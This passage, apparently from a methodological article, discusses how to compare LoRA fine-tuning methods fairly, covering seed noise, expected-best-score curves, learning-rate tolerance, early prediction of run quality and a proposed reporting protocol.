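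Selection noise of 0.25 to 0.5 points is too small to explain by itself the remaining gaps of 1 to 2 points between LoRA methods. But chance also widens these gaps, because each is between the best and worst of several methods. With five equally good methods, the gap averages 2.3 standard errors, which is 0.7 points if each method's best score has a standard error of 0.3 points and 1.9 points if it is 0.8. Gemma's accuracy near the peak varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.9 points. The Llama results come from single runs, so if Llama varies as much, five equally good methods could have produced gaps as large as the 1.75 and 1.81 points that Lee and colleagues found.

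Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds, and reporting only the new runs, removes the advantage it gained from lucky training runs, but the setting may still suit the particular questions used to choose it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) warns that aggressive tuning on noisy scores can select a setting that does worse on new data. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), this problem may appear only after a search has covered many settings, and researchers have not agreed on a remedy. The usual precaution is to choose settings on validation questions and keep the test questions for the final measurement. Choosing on the test questions tends to favor methods with more runs or more erratic scores.

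Few papers document these precautions. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed the papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's PEFT library, a widely used collection of fine-tuning methods. Of the 64 eligible papers, only seven documented choosing among at least three learning rates for each method on separate validation data, and nine documented training both the new method and its main baseline more than once. Most of the other papers were unclear on these points, so some of their developers may have taken more care than they reported.

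Li and colleagues ran such a comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with six methods and three adapter sizes, chose each learning rate on a separate set of GSM8K questions, and averaged the results over three seeds. Five of the six methods came first or tied for first in at least one of the six combinations of model and adapter size. In five combinations, the best and worst methods differed by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The methods differed more consistently in forgetting, with plain LoRA's loss on general text rising least in four of the six combinations.

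### The expected best score at each budget

A single best score hides how many runs it took. Dodge and colleagues recommend a curve that shows the expected best validation score for each number of runs. Suppose a random search has produced N scores, sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. The estimated best score after n runs is

E(n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

where the sum goes over all N scores. The term (i/N)ⁿ is the chance that n random draws all come from the lowest i scores, so the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the best score drawn. For n = 1, the formula gives the plain average. It needs no training beyond the search itself.

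In the Gemma results, which method wins can depend on the tuning budget. The table applies the formula to MiLoRA and DoRA at batch size 64, assuming a researcher picks learning rates at random from the twelve that Lee and colleagues tested.

| Learning rates tried | MiLoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 6 | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| 12 | 19.8% | 20.4% |

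MiLoRA is the better choice for someone who can try only one or two rates, because it does better at most of the low ones. DoRA has the higher peak and leads from about five tries onward. (The peaks differ by only 0.8 points, which is about two standard errors.)

The curve also depends on the search range. If the researcher picks only from the four rates between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³, DoRA leads from the first try, 19.6% to 19.3%. Teja S and colleagues therefore treat the search range as part of the method and ask developers to publish a range with each new optimizer.

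Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in practice. Logistic regression classified the sentiment of film reviews better than a neural network when the search had fewer than 10 runs, and worse when it had more. On a related task, keeping the weights of a pretrained model called ELMo frozen worked better with a budget between 6 hours and a day, while fine-tuning them worked better with 10 days.

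In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the formula tends to give values that are too low and derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, where they compared three estimators. The two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, which can happen when biased estimates vary less than unbiased ones.

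Uncertainty about the curve matters more than this small bias. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced confidence bands for these curves, but with 48 runs the bands gave no useful information beyond a budget of about 8 runs. Lourie and colleagues assumed that scores near the optimum follow a simple curve plus normal noise, which made the bands much narrower and let them extend beyond 48 runs. They checked this against 1,024 runs in each of three settings, one of which was supervised fine-tuning of a small language model.

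### Tolerance of a poor learning rate

A method that works at many learning rates saves money even if its best score is no higher, because its users need fewer runs. This is a good reason to prefer some LoRA variants, but it doesn't show up when comparing best scores. Melis and colleagues argue that papers should routinely identify methods that work well only in a narrow range of settings.

PiSSA has a modest advantage of this kind in the Gemma results. Lee and colleagues tested each method at twelve learning rates and three batch sizes, and marked the combinations that scored at least 18.5%, about 90% of the highest score. PiSSA reached that level in 11 of 36 combinations, MiLoRA in 9, plain LoRA in 8, and DoRA and Init[AB] in 7 each. At batch size 64, the learning rates that reached it span a factor of 5.6 for PiSSA and 3.2 for LoRA.

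A method can do well at a common default learning rate without having a wide range of good rates. PiSSA leads LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁵ mostly because of where its good range lies. This helps people who use that rate without checking, but publishing a better default for LoRA would remove most of the advantage. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA can also work well with a fixed rate of 10⁻³.

Papers can report these merits separately from the best score. They can give the score at a named default, the ratio of the highest to the lowest learning rate that scores within one point of the best, and the expected best score after one run and after three. A claim such as "equal at its best, but 3 points better after a single run" would be more useful than an unexplained 3-point gain.

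### Cheaper ways to tune

A sweep can start with learning rates about three times apart, which covers a factor of 1,000 in 7 runs. Two more runs, one on either side of the best rate, bring the spacing there close to that of Lee and colleagues, whose full grid would take 13 runs over the same range. They recommend keeping the batch size small or medium and tuning the learning rate first. Runs on a smaller model may help to find a suitable batch size, and LoRA runs may help to find a learning rate for full fine-tuning.

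Another approach is to stop bad runs before they use much compute. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict the final score of a LoRA run from 10 measurements of its first 100 updates, such as the stability of the loss, and 14 measurements of the training data, such as the share of near duplicates. They trained and tested the predictor on more than 1,300 complete runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different datasets and settings.

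On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 1.47 points on the MMLU exam, and 95% of predictions were within 3 points of the actual score. If a team had finished only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55%, it would have saved 58% of the compute and kept 94.5% of the runs that reached that score. With a threshold of 70%, it would have saved 86% of the compute and kept 84% of the runs that reached 70%.

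These savings don't count the complete runs used to train the predictor. Luo and colleagues also had to train a new predictor for each model, and with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B the typical error rose to 5 points. The method therefore suits organizations that fine-tune the same model many times. It is accurate enough to rule out clearly bad learning rates but not to choose between methods that differ by 1 or 2 points, because only half of its predictions were within 1 point even on the main model.

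### A reporting protocol

Researchers can report much of what readers need without extra experiments. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of search runs and 8% the range searched. The following protocol adds the checks that mattered most in the comparisons of fine-tuning methods.

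1. Before the sweep, choose the score that will decide between settings, set aside validation questions for it, and give every method the same compute. If the model's earlier abilities matter, set a limit on forgetting too.
2. Sweep the learning rate separately for each method, including the baseline, with neighboring rates no more than about three times apart. Extend the sweep until the best rate has worse rates on both sides, then test one more rate on each side of it. Repeat the sweep at every batch size or rank in the comparison.
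3. If a method has extra settings, report its result with their default values and again after tuning them. Count all of these runs as part of its budget.
4. Train the chosen version of each method again with at least five new seeds. Test these models on questions that played no part in the choice, and report the average difference with its standard error.
5. Publish the score and training time of every run, including failed ones. Report the expected best score at several budgets, the range of good learning rates and the score at a common default.

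With one batch size, one rank and no extra settings, this takes about 14 runs per method: 7 for the first sweep, 2 to refine it and 5 with new seeds. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, five seeds per method give a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5), or about 0.5 points, for the difference. That is enough to detect a gain of somewhat more than 1 point. Each method would need about 20 seeds for a gain of half a point to reach two standard errors.
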